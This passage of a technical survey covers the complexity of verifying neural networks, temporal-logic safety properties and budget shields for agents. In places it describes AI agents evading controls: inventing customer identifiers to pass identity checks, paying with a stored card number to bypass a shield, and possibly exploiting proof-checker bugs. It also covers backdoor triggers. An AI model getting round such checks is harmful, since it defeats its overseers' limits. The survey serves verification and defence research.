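The method still works if earlier layers let each token interact with its neighbours. Let $R$ be the number of tokens that can influence one term. The verifier moves through the prompt and stores only the last $R - 1$ tokens. This takes time $|\Sigma|^{O(R)}$ times a polynomial, where $|\Sigma|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For a fixed vocabulary, verification is therefore FPT in $R$, however long the prompt is. But $R$ has to be very small if the vocabulary is large. For $R = 3$, there are about 17 million combinations of three tokens if each token is one of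 256 bytes, but $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ with a vocabulary of 50,000.

Certification becomes coNP-complete with two heads that read the whole prompt, because the verifier can no longer multiply out a single denominator. It is also coNP-complete with two layers that each have one such head. The tractable case is therefore narrow compared with language models, which have many heads and dozens of layers.

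Some verifiers let the numbers that represent a token vary within a range, instead of choosing tokens from a list. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that bounding the output of one attention head is then NP-hard even for two tokens, so a short context alone doesn't make this tractable. The problem is hard because each attention score is a product of two vectors that can both vary, the query from the position the head is working on and the key from the position it reads. If the query is fixed and the other tokens vary within boxes or ellipsoids, a computer can find the exact worst case in polynomial time. It can also do this when each token may change only to one of a list of substitutes.

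### Output fed back as input

When a model's output has no length limit, checking its response to even a single prompt can be hard. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that, with a suitable encoding of relative positions, softmax transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation. Therefore, no algorithm can decide in general whether such a transformer will ever produce a particular token in response to a given prompt.

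A short context window limits what a transformer can compute, but predicting its behavior can still be hard. *Position* (2026) studies systems that append a transformer's output to its input and let the transformer read only a small window at a time. Even with a window of two tokens, one fixed transformer can simulate any Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of its input. Predicting what such a system will eventually do is PSPACE-hard.

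### Guarantees for trained transformers

According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), only a few works address the verification of transformers. Most proofs that cover a whole region of inputs concern small image classifiers, which treat image patches as tokens. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026, for example, have about 70,000 parameters.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) improves the bounds that verifiers use for softmax. Suppose a verifier has only a range for each score and must find the lowest possible weighted average of the values. The minimum occurs when the positions with the lowest values get their highest possible scores and the rest get their lowest. After sorting the values, the verifier only needs to try each place to split the list. For 49 tokens, there are 50 candidates instead of $2^{49}$.

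With this method, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested a 49-token model that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03, they proved robustness for 92.5 per cent of the correctly classified images, compared with 46.5 per cent using standard linear bounds. For all ten digits and the same permitted change, a 16-token model reached only 1.2 per cent. Longer contexts also weakened the bounds. On synthetic attention problems, the proportion proved robust fell from 18 per cent with 4 tokens to 0.7 per cent with 16 and zero with 32 or more.

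Work on language models has so far produced guarantees for individual parts. Ataei used a new method to bound how far the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, can move when the head's inputs change slightly. The bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from linear bound propagation. But each bound covers only one of the model's 144 heads, and the model also has other layers. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies blocks of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and combines the results using a theorem proved in Lean. Some of the error bounds come from measurements on recorded inputs, so the paper does not claim a guarantee for all inputs.

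None of this work proves that a deployed language model avoids a forbidden output on every prompt, even when prompts are limited to ten tokens. A model with a trillion parameters is more than ten million times as large as the vision transformers in the competition.

For larger models, researchers have obtained guarantees by restricting the prompts. Feng and Stiller trained versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion parameters to memorise invented 16-character secrets and refuse to reveal them. For each of 48 combinations of a secret and a model, they then ran all 4,096 prompts that a fixed template allows. In 18 cases no prompt revealed the secret, which is a complete proof for those prompts. Testing 256 random prompts would have missed every leak in about 41 per cent of the other 30 cases. The proof also depends on how the computer runs the model. One of the 48 verdicts changed when Feng and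 Stiller processed eight prompts at a time instead of one.

Another option is to fix a single prompt and bound the probability of a harmful response. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using automatic checks for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. Its verifier builds a tree of possible responses and always extends the most probable unfinished one. Suppose it has found safe responses with a total probability of 0.90 and harmful ones with a total of 0.02. The remaining 0.08 is undecided, so the probability of a safe response lies between 0.90 and 0.98. This is enough to show that the model meets a required minimum of 0.90 on that prompt, but not one of 0.99.

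*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) searches the same kind of tree but steers towards harmful responses. The search gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm, even when harmful responses are too rare for sampling to find. This bound can prove that a prompt is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

Although the full tree has up to $50{,}000^L$ responses of $L$ tokens, the search in *BEAVER* can stop early. At any length, fewer than 10,000 partial responses can have a probability above 0.0001, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. For responses of up to 100 tokens, examining all of these takes at most a million runs of the model. This works well when a few responses account for most of the probability, as with short answers. A long essay can have so many possible wordings that each is extremely unlikely, and the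 undecided probability may then stay close to 1.

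## The form of the safety property

The same system can be easy or hard to check, depending on the safety property. Planning is NP-hard if a budget must hold at every step but takes polynomial time if the budget must hold only on average. Constraints on single bits of a network's output can be harder to check than linear constraints. Difficulty also depends on the logic used to express the constraint and on whether a network's inputs, its weights or its internal structure may vary.

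### Two temporal logics

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run, and a system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. The main operators are X ("at the next step"), F ("now or later"), G ("always") and U ("until"). For the level crossing, the constraint is

$$\mathrm{G}(\text{train on crossing} \rightarrow \text{gate closed}).$$

Computation tree logic (CTL) puts A ("on every run from here") or E ("on some run from here") in front of each operator. The crossing constraint then starts with AG instead of G. CTL can also require that shutdown always remain possible:

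$$\mathrm{AG}\,\mathrm{EF}\,\text{off}.$$

The constraint that a system can always be switched off means that from every state the system can reach, some run leads to the state "off". No LTL formula expresses this. Suppose a machine that is on can either stay on or switch off, so it satisfies the constraint. Without the switch, the machine violates it. But the only run left, staying on forever, was also a run of the original machine, so the new machine satisfies every LTL formula that the original did.

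A CTL formula is true or false at each state, so a computer can start with the formula's smallest parts and mark the states where each part is true. For the shutdown constraint, the computer searches backwards from "off" to mark every state that can lead there, then checks that the system can't reach an unmarked state. The time this takes is proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the system.

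This method fails for LTL because a formula can hold on one run from a state and fail on another. The standard method instead builds an automaton, a small machine that reads a run step by step and recognises violations. For the constraint "every request eventually gets an answer", it works like this:

1. The automaton has two states, "searching" and "unanswered". It starts in "searching" and may move to "unanswered" at any request that gets no immediate answer. It can stay there only as long as no answer comes.
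2. The computer pairs each state of the system with each state of the automaton, and keeps the moves that both can make together.
3. It looks for a reachable loop of pairs in which the automaton stays in "unanswered". Such a loop gives a run with a request that never gets an answer. If there is no loop, the system satisfies the constraint.

In general, the automaton has to record which parts of the formula the rest of the run must satisfy. A formula of length $|\varphi|$ has at most $|\varphi|$ parts and therefore up to $2^{|\varphi|}$ combinations, which is why the running time of $2^{|\varphi|} \cdot |S|$ is exponential in the formula's length. Some constraints need a large automaton. For example, if a device must not begin by sending the same 20-bit code twice in a row, the automaton has to remember the first 20 bits, which takes more than a million states.

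LTL model checking is fixed-parameter tractable in the length of the formula when the input lists every state of the system. At a billion steps per second, checking a system of size one million takes about a second for an LTL formula of length 10 and about 12 days for one of length 30. Checking a CTL formula of length 30 on the same system takes 0.03 seconds.

CTL loses its advantage in checking whether a list of requirements is consistent, meaning that at least one system could satisfy them all. This problem is PSPACE-complete for LTL but EXPTIME-complete for CTL. Lück and colleagues parameterized it by the nesting depth of the operators together with the formula's pathwidth, which is like treewidth but with the bags in a row. With this parameter, checking consistency is FPT if AX is the only operator, but W[1]-hard if formulas can use AG, which most safety constraints need.

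### Finer measures of a formula

A long formula can have a simple structure, so *LTL Fragments are Hard for Standard Parameterisations* (Lück and Meier, 2015) examines more precise parameters than length. Three describe the formula: its temporal depth (how deeply the temporal operators nest), the number of different propositions, and the treewidth of its syntax graph. Two describe the state graph: its treewidth and the largest number of moves from any state. The problem remained hard for almost every combination of these parameters.

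One of their proofs, which follows A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke, translates 3-SAT into a system that sets the formula's variables one after another. From the start, the system moves to "A true" or "A false", from there to "B true" or "B false", and so on. For 100 variables it has 201 states and $2^{100}$ runs, one for each assignment. A run makes the clause "A or B or not C" false if it visits "A false", "B false" and "C true", which LTL expresses as

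$$\mathrm{F}(\text{A false}) \wedge \mathrm{F}(\text{B false}) \wedge \mathrm{F}(\text{C true}).$$

The constraint requires every run to make at least one clause false. A violation is then a run that makes all the clauses true, so finding one solves 3-SAT. In this proof the temporal depth is 1, no state has more than two moves, and the state graph has treewidth at most 3. CTL can't encode the problem this way, because each F must have its own path quantifier, A or E. For example, EF(A false) ∧ EF(B false) would allow a different run for each half.

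The number of propositions in this proof grows with the number of variables, but one proposition $p$ is enough if the formula can use X. The system marks each "true" state with $p$, and the formula refers to the fifth variable as XXXXX$p$. The syntax graph then has treewidth at most 2, but the temporal depth grows. The table gives Lück and Meier's results. "coNP-complete" and "PSPACE-complete" mean that the problem has that complexity even when the parameter is constant, and "W[1]-hard" applies to finding a violation.

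| Parameter | Only X | Only F | All operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal depth | W[1]-hard | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Temporal depth, moves per state and treewidth of the state graph | FPT | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Number of propositions | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Treewidth of the formula | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Temporal depth and treewidth of the formula | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard | PSPACE-complete |
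| Length of the formula | FPT | FPT | FPT |

The exception in the second row is a short-horizon check. A formula of temporal depth 20 whose only temporal operator is X depends on just the first 20 moves of a run. If each state has two possible moves, there are about a million such sequences. Lück and Meier left open whether small treewidth in both the formula and the state graph would help.

### Inputs, triggers and weights

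For neural networks, the usual question is whether a fixed network behaves correctly on every permitted input. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, also considers questions in which something else varies. These are some of the results for ReLU networks:

| Question | What varies | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output always stay within its limits? | Every input | coNP-complete |
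| Is the output independent of certain secret inputs? | Every pair of inputs that differ only in the secret part | coNP-complete |
| Does some trigger force a particular classification? | Some trigger, every other input | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Can a fault in the weights cause a forbidden output? | Some weights, some input | $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete |
| Is the output safe under every such fault? | All weights, every input | $\forall\mathbb{R}$-complete |

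A verifier can check whether secret inputs affect a network's output by running two copies of the network with the same public inputs and different secret ones, and checking that the outputs agree. Existing tools can do this once someone has written the front end.

The trigger question concerns backdoors. An attacker who supplies training data may teach an image classifier to give a certain answer whenever a particular patch of pixels appears. The question is whether some patch has this effect for every choice of the remaining pixels. Problems of this "some, then every" form make up the class $\Sigma_2^p$, one level above NP and coNP. A patch of nine pixels with 16 grey levels per pixel has about 69 billion possible values, and checking each value is itself a verification problem. Wurm's result implies that no method can always replace this search with polynomially many verification queries,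 unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

The proof works only if patch values come from a finite list. If they can vary continuously, an attacker can set a pixel to 1/2, which in Wurm's construction makes both a variable and its negation false. It is an open question whether the continuous problem is equally hard. Wurm suggests that intermediate values may explain why detectors that search over continuous values sometimes report triggers nobody planted.

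Weights can change through memory errors, deliberate attacks or the imprecision of analog chips. Suppose every neuron outputs its weighted sum, with no ReLU. If the weights are fixed, the network computes a linear function, and we can answer the usual questions about its inputs in polynomial time with linear programming. If the weights can vary within given ranges, its output can involve products of unknowns. For example, if an input of 1 passes through two successive connections that share the weight $q$, the output is $q^2$. If the forbidden output is 2 and $q$ lies between 1 and 2, the only violation is $q = \sqrt{2}$, which is irrational.

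The matching complexity class is the existential theory of the reals, written $\exists\mathbb{R}$. It contains the problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class lies between NP and PSPACE. Wurm proves that the fault question is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete even for networks without ReLU. The class $\forall\mathbb{R}$ contains the same problems as $\exists\mathbb{R}$ with the yes and no answers swapped.

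The proof starts from a problem in which unknown numbers between 1/2 and 2 must satisfy equations of the forms $a + b = c$ and $ab = 1$. Each unknown becomes the weight on a connection from an input fixed at 1, so some neuron outputs its value. For $ab = 1$, the network computes $aq$ by passing $a$ through another connection with weight $q$. It also uses $q$ on a connection from the input, so that $q$ is an output too. The forbidden region consists of outputs with $q = b$, $aq = 1$ and $a + b = c$ for all the equations. A fault can therefore cause a forbidden output exactly when the equations have a solution.

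The problem stays hard even if better hardware shrinks the permitted error in each weight in inverse proportion to any fixed power of the number of weights. But the proof needs some weights that the network uses twice, as convolutional networks do, and Wurm leaves open the cases where each weight occurs only once or only one weight is faulty. If each weight can take only finitely many listed values, a violation again has a short description, and the fault question is in NP.

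Many complete verifiers translate a network into linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables. Unless $\exists\mathbb{R}$ = NP, no such translation of polynomial size can handle continuous weight faults in general. Interval bounds still give safe estimates. For instance, if two consecutive weights each lie between 0.99 and 1.01, an input of 1 produces an output between 0.9801 and 1.0201.

### The circuit behind a behaviour

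Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding a circuit, a small set of neurons that produces it. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard such circuits are to find. A circuit is sufficient if it still gives the same output as the whole network after all the other neurons are removed. Deciding whether there is a sufficient circuit with at most $u$ neurons is NP-complete for a single input. For all inputs it is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, because the question is then whether some circuit works for every input, which has the same form as the trigger question.

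Adolfi and colleagues tried the network's depth, number of inputs, number of outputs, largest weight and largest constant term as parameters. They also tried the same measures for the circuit, plus its width and total number of neurons. The problem is W[1]-hard even with all of these parameters combined.

The proof encodes CLIQUE, the problem of deciding whether a group contains $k$ people who are all friends with each other. The network has one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each friendship, and an output neuron. A friendship neuron is active only if the circuit includes the neurons of both friends, and the output is positive only if at least $k(k-1)/2$ friendship neurons are active. For $k = 10$, the circuit may have at most $45 + 10 + 2 = 57$ neurons. It needs at least 45 friendship neurons plus the input and output, which leaves room for only ten people, so they must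 all be friends with each other. The network has two hidden layers, so keeping networks shallow does not make circuits easy to find.

The problem is FPT in the total number of neurons in the network, because a computer can try every subset, but that is practical only for a few dozen neurons. Adolfi and colleagues found more useful tractable cases by asking for less:

- A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the behaviour on one input and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. A computer can remove neurons in a fixed order and use binary search to find a point where removing one more changes the output. For 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten tests.
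- Finding neurons that respond strongly to one given set of inputs and weakly to another takes polynomial time.
- Checking whether a behaviour on one input survives the removal of any $k$ neurons from a chosen set is FPT in the size of that set. For all inputs, the parameter must also include the number of input neurons.

A quasi-minimal circuit may still contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that common methods, which remove one component at a time, mostly find quasi-minimal circuits. They suggest this helps explain why the resulting circuits can be larger than necessary or fail on new inputs.

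In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use verifiers to test circuits on continuous regions of inputs. They give the network and a copy of the circuit the same input, and α,β-CROWN checks whether the outputs stay close throughout the region. In their experiments on image models, tiny changes to the input broke this agreement for circuits that earlier methods had found by sampling.

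Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of "minimal". A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it. Suppose a circuit has three components that output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and combines them by exclusive or. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the result is $x_2$. Removing any one component changes the result, so the circuit is locally minimal, even though the component that outputs $x_2$ would be enough on its own. Finding a locally minimal circuit among 1,000 components can take on the order of a million tests, and for a continuous region each test is a full verification query.

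### What a specifier can control

The simplest way to shorten an LTL formula is to split it. Three requirements of length 10 joined by "and" form a formula of length 32, which by the estimate above takes about 50 days to check on a system of size one million. Checking them separately takes three seconds and gives the same answer, because every run satisfies all three exactly when every run satisfies each one. Assumptions are harder to split. For the requirement "if the sensor keeps working and the operator responds, the gate closes", a check that uses only one assumption may report a false violation.

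The choice of logic depends on the requirement. A rule about forbidden states takes little computation to check in either logic. A requirement that some option, such as shutdown, stay open requires CTL.

A constraint on a network's inputs or outputs can be nonlinear and still keep verification in coNP if it limits a convex quantity. In one of Wurm's examples, the property to verify is that an output reveals its input, meaning that any two inputs whose outputs lie in a given region are at most $\delta$ apart. Euclidean distance involves squares, but the problem is still only coNP-complete. Once a verifier fixes which neurons are active, linear inequalities describe the possible pairs of inputs. Because distance is convex, its maximum over these pairs, if it has one, occurs at a corner, which has a short description. If the specification could include arbitrary polynomial equations on the inputs,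 the problem would be $\exists\mathbb{R}$-hard even for a trivial network.

The specifier also chooses which inputs and errors the property covers. Checking a circuit on one input, or against a finite list of errors, is easier than checking the general case but gives a narrower guarantee.

Complete independence from secret inputs is the easiest property to state, but it may be the wrong one. Wurm points out that a trained network will almost always fail this test, often by an amount too small to matter. Wurm's alternative compares two groups of inputs and requires every output from one group to be close to some output from the other. This "every, then some" pattern moves the problem up to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, though whether the problem is complete for that level is open. A simpler tolerance requires that changing only the secret inputs never move any output by more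 than $\delta$. Two copies of the network are again enough to check this, so the problem stays in coNP.

A formal definition can also fail to capture the intended property. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván examined a widely used definition that calls a circuit good if it is faithful, complete and minimal. They found circuits that meet all three conditions but contain smaller circuits that also meet them.

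Broad harms are harder still to define. "Never output this 16-character password" is a precise condition on text. "Never reveal the password" also forbids spelling it backwards, translating it into Morse code or spreading it over several answers, and no list of such tricks is complete. For a rule such as "never help anyone build a weapon", engineers could use a second network to classify each answer as harmful or harmless, and verify the two networks together. A proof would then show only that the classifier never flags an answer, so any harmful answer it misses would count as safe. Even a perfect classifier could not always decide from the text alone, because whether chemical instructions are dangerous can depend on who receives them.

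## Designing systems whose constraints can be checked

Designers can choose many of the parameters that make a system easy or hard to check, such as the unit it uses to count costs. They can also leave the largest part of a system unverified and put a small, verified component between it and the outside world. Either choice usually makes the system somewhat less capable, though researchers have measured the loss in only a few cases.

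### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company uses a software agent to buy computing time and data for a research project. The agent takes up to 50 steps, each step costs between $0 and $15, and total spending must never exceed $400. The engineers describe the agent's situation with 200 abstract states, one for each combination of project stage (25), access level (four), and whether a manager has approved the next purchase.

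A planner can find the best policy that is certain to stay within the limit by adding the running total to the state, as McMahan and Zhu do. If costs are in whole dollars, 50 steps can produce at most 751 totals, so there are about 150,000 augmented states. The table shows what happens when the engineers change the design. The times assume ten actions with fixed costs and a billion operations per second.

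| Design | Totals | Augmented states | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, one budget in whole dollars | 751 | 150,200 | 15 seconds |
| 100 steps | 1,501 | 300,200 | 1 minute |
| One more yes-or-no fact in each state | 751 | 300,400 | 1 minute |
| Cents instead of dollars | 75,001 | 15 million | 25 minutes |
| A second budget in whole units | 564,001 | 113 million | 3 hours |
| Two budgets, both in hundredths | $5.6 \times 10^9$ | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 3.6 years |

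Prices rarely come in whole dollars, so the planner would have to round each one up. The recorded total is then never below the true one, so the agent can't overspend. But rounding wastes up to 99 cents per step, or $49.50 over 50 steps, which is about an eighth of the limit. In McMahan and Zhu's random tests, an allowance of 10 per cent of the budget reduced reward only slightly. The loss can be much larger if rounding puts a single valuable purchase just over the limit.

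A second budget adds more work to verification than a finer unit does, but the engineers may be able to avoid it. Suppose an agent that runs for 50 steps may read at most 400 customer records in total, and up to 15 in one step. Lowering the limit to eight records per step keeps the total within 400, since $50 \times 8 = 400$, and needs no counter. The disadvantage is that the agent can't read nine records in the last step even if it read none in the first 49.

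The counter doesn't have to increase the amount of data an agent needs for learning. McMahan and Zhu's general bound grows with the number of totals, but Yu and colleagues point out that when costs are known, the counter's next value can be calculated from its current one. The agent then only has to estimate how the original 200 states change.

### Shielding

Blocking every action that could make overspending unavoidable is enough to keep an agent under $400, even without the best policy. A component that does this is called a shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a function that assigns a set of permitted actions to each state. The agent carries out its own choice if it is in the set, and otherwise has to take another action from the set.

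For the purchasing agent, the shield needs a table of reserves. The reserve $R_h(s)$ is the smallest amount of money with which the agent can be sure of getting from step $h$ to the end, starting in state $s$. It can be above zero, for example because a rented server keeps charging until the agent closes the account. A computer works backwards from $R_{51}(s) = 0$:

$$R_h(s) = \min_a \Big( c_{\max}(s, a) + \max_{s'} R_{h+1}(s') \Big).$$

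Here $c_{\max}(s,a)$ is the highest possible cost of action $a$, and $s'$ ranges over the states to which $a$ can lead. While the agent is running, the shield handles each proposed action as follows:

1. It adds up the money already spent, the highest possible cost of the action, and the largest reserve among the possible next states.
2. If the sum is at most $400, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield blocks it, and the agent chooses again from the permitted actions.
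3. After the action, the shield adds the actual charge to the total.

Suppose the agent has spent $380 of a $400 budget and proposes to buy a $12 dataset, after which it would still need $10 to close its accounts. The total would be $402, so the shield blocks the purchase, even though the dataset alone would have left $8.

If the starting reserve is at most $400, the shield always permits at least one action, the one with the lowest value in the formula. Computing the table's 10,000 entries takes about 20 million operations, or 0.02 seconds. The shield doesn't list possible totals, so the amounts can be in cents without adding computation.

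The cost of the check depends only on the states, actions and budgets in the shield's own model, not on the size of the agent's neural network. Even a language model with a trillion parameters only proposes actions, and the limit holds whatever it proposes. The hardness results about depth, width and context length therefore do not apply to this constraint.

With two budgets, a separate table of reserves for each is not enough, because the action that saves the most money may read the most records. Deciding whether a safe action exists is then NP-hard in general. A designer can avoid this by giving the agent an action in every state that uses none of any budget, such as stopping. McMahan and Zhu's analysis implies that the agent then never reaches a dead end if it takes only actions that are certain to stay within its remaining budgets. All reserves are zero, and the shield makes one comparison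 per budget. Stopping without using any budget is often possible for a software agent but not for a car at high speed.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shields in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one test, where the agent can slip into lava, shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept it a minimum distance away that depended on the threshold. In another test, an opponent chases the agent and the shield permits no risk of capture. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent. Because the shield accounted for the opponent's worst moves, the agent didn't have to learn evasion by being caught. A shield can therefore help an agent learn, at least in worlds small enough to model completely.

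### Filters for language-model agents

Most safeguards for language-model agents are weaker than this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce constraints. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65 per cent. However, the guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

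In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and Sah (2026) measured how such filters affect agents' performance. They tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The filter stopped up to 94 per cent of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks correctly and without a violation. The filter also made conversations longer and used more computation.

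Even a small failure rate matters over a long task. If an agent attempts 20 forbidden actions and the filter independently catches each with probability 0.94, it catches all of them only 29 per cent of the time. A filter that blocks single actions also doesn't check whether the agent can still finish its task. A shield can check this if engineers include the goal in its model, so that it also blocks actions after which success is no longer certain. That requires a much more detailed model than a spending limit does.

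The 5 per cent figure may depend more on the two models than on filters, since stronger models might find a permitted route after a refusal. Dantas and colleagues note that no one had replicated the result, and they give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty of evidence.

### When a shield's guarantee fails

Every action has to go through the shield. If the purchasing agent can also run arbitrary commands, it may find a stored card number and pay with it. Engineers can prevent this by giving the agent a fixed list of tools and keeping the payment details outside its reach.

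The costs in the model must also be true upper limits. A subscription that renews automatically, for example, can charge the company after the agent has finished. The company could ask its payment provider to reject any charge above the declared maximum, so that it doesn't have to assume sellers will stay within the limit.

The shield also needs accurate information about the current state. If a language model reads the company's emails and reports whether a manager has approved a purchase, its mistakes can make the shield permit the wrong action. In Sah and Sah's tests, most successes that involved a violation occurred because models invented customer identifiers to get past a required identity check. An approval recorded in a database entry that only the manager can change would be harder to fake.

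Shields that allow small risks have to account for the whole run, because a risk of 1 per cent at each step can reach 39 per cent over 50 steps. Engineers can treat the permitted risk as another budget, which requires another counter.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the shield has to learn them, and the quality of its data limits its guarantee. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how a strict shield prevents the agent from collecting the data that would show which other actions are safe. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one set of data to extend the shield and another to certify it. If the same data did both, an unsafe region that looked safe because of lucky runs could be certified by those same runs.

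A shield enforces only the constraint it was built for. The purchasing agent can still spend $399 on useless data.

### Certificates

A shield has to run for as long as the agent does. If the policy is fixed, engineers can instead ask its producer for a certificate, which is evidence that anyone can check in less time than it takes to find.

For the purchasing agent, a certificate can be a table of amounts $W_h(s)$, one for each step and state. A checker confirms that $W_1$ is at most $400 in the starting state and that no amount is negative. For every step and state, it also confirms that the highest cost of the policy's action, plus $W_{h+1}$ in any possible next state, is at most $W_h(s)$. With 200 possible next states, this takes about two million comparisons. If the table passes, the policy can't overspend. The table can come from a planner, an engineer or a language model, because a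 faulty table fails the check.

Checking a second budget takes a second table and another two million comparisons, even though finding a policy that respects both budgets is NP-hard. The certificate thus moves the difficult work from the checker to the producer. This works if the policy depends only on the state and the step number. If it also depends on past spending, the certificate may need an entry for each running total.

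An invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves once inside, serves the same purpose for constraints without a budget. For systems with continuous variables, engineers often describe this set with a barrier function, which is at most zero inside the set and positive outside it. Suppose a heater reduces the difference $x$ between a tank's temperature and its target to $0.8x$ every minute, while outside influences change it by at most 1 degree. Engineers can use the function $b(x) = |x| - 5$ to prove that a tank that starts within 5 degrees of its target stays within 5 degrees for any number of minutes, because the difference after each minute is at most $0.8 \times 5 + 1 = 5$.

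A similar function can bound the risk for random systems. Suppose $V$ is never negative, is at least 1 in every forbidden state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching a forbidden state is then at most the value of $V$ at the start. If that value is 0.01, the risk is at most 1 per cent over any number of steps.

Ammann's programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) proposes training neural networks to serve as such functions when nobody can write one by hand. AI searches for the function, while the checker stays small. The checker still has to confirm the conditions at every state, which is a network verification problem with one input per state variable. If a neural controller chooses the actions, the verification problem includes that network too. Both networks therefore need few inputs and layers, or few undecided neurons.

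We can't expect every safe system to have a short certificate. Such certificates would imply NP = coNP if they existed for all safe ReLU networks, and NP = PSPACE if they existed for all safe systems described by circuits.

If programs can use unlimited memory, any given set of rules will fail to prove some safe programs safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents. A classical argument for this kind of result starts from the assumption that a rulebook approves every safe program and no unsafe one. A computer could then run any program while searching for an approval, and eventually either the program would do something forbidden or the approval would turn up. The computer could therefore decide whether any program is safe, which Alan Turing's 1936 work on halting rules out.

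Designers don't have to certify every safe program, only to find one that does the job and has a proof.

### What AI-written proofs show

A program of a few lines can search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and delete a database if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if the hypothesis is true, so nobody could certify it while the hypothesis was open. This changed on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean.

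Five days later, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. The first proof was therefore more than 200 times as long as it needed to be. The length of the first certificate an AI finds can be a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove.

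Another Lean project shows the advantage of a general argument over checking cases. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only up to height $10^8$, which has 240 million lines and took more than 240,000 processor hours to build. The general proof covers every height. Similarly, an invariant can be much shorter than a check of every run up to some number of steps.

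Checking the long proof took little time. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), the exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. One checker accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80.

Proof checkers can have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for, though Breitner had not seen any agent do this on its own initiative. In response, Breitner built the faster of Sutherland's two checkers, which comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it never accepts a false statement.

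*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists four conditions for trusting such a result: the formal statement matches what people mean by the hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves that exact statement, and the proof is valid. Computers can check the last three equally well for a safety certificate, but the first is much harder. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in two lines of Lean, which experts had vetted long before the proof appeared. The statement for the purchasing agent has to include what each action can cost and what it can lead to.

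Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks don't explain the proof. Engineers can rely on a certificate they don't understand if they understand the statement it proves. But they need a new certificate when they change the system, and an unreadable one does little to help them predict which changes will break it.

AI may make it practical to redo the proof after each change. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that verification used to be an overhead but now makes AI-speed development possible. The paper describes one specialist's experience and doesn't claim that others would have the same success. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* gives an example from industry, where the company Harmonic used its AI to fix bugs in a C library for arithmetic with large numbers and to prove that a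 faster version was equivalent to the original. The original program served as the specification, so nobody had to write one.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems around this division of work. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the outputs against both. For the purchasing agent, the world model corresponds to the 200 states with their costs, the specification to the $400 limit, and the verifier to the shield.

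Their argument starts from other dangerous technology, such as critical infrastructure, which already has to meet strict safety standards. AI systems may soon be at least as critical, so above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe, which tests alone can't do.

The largest public attempt to develop the idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British research agency ARIA. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original goal of building a "gatekeeper" AI to keep other AI agents within agreed limits in applications such as balancing an electricity grid.

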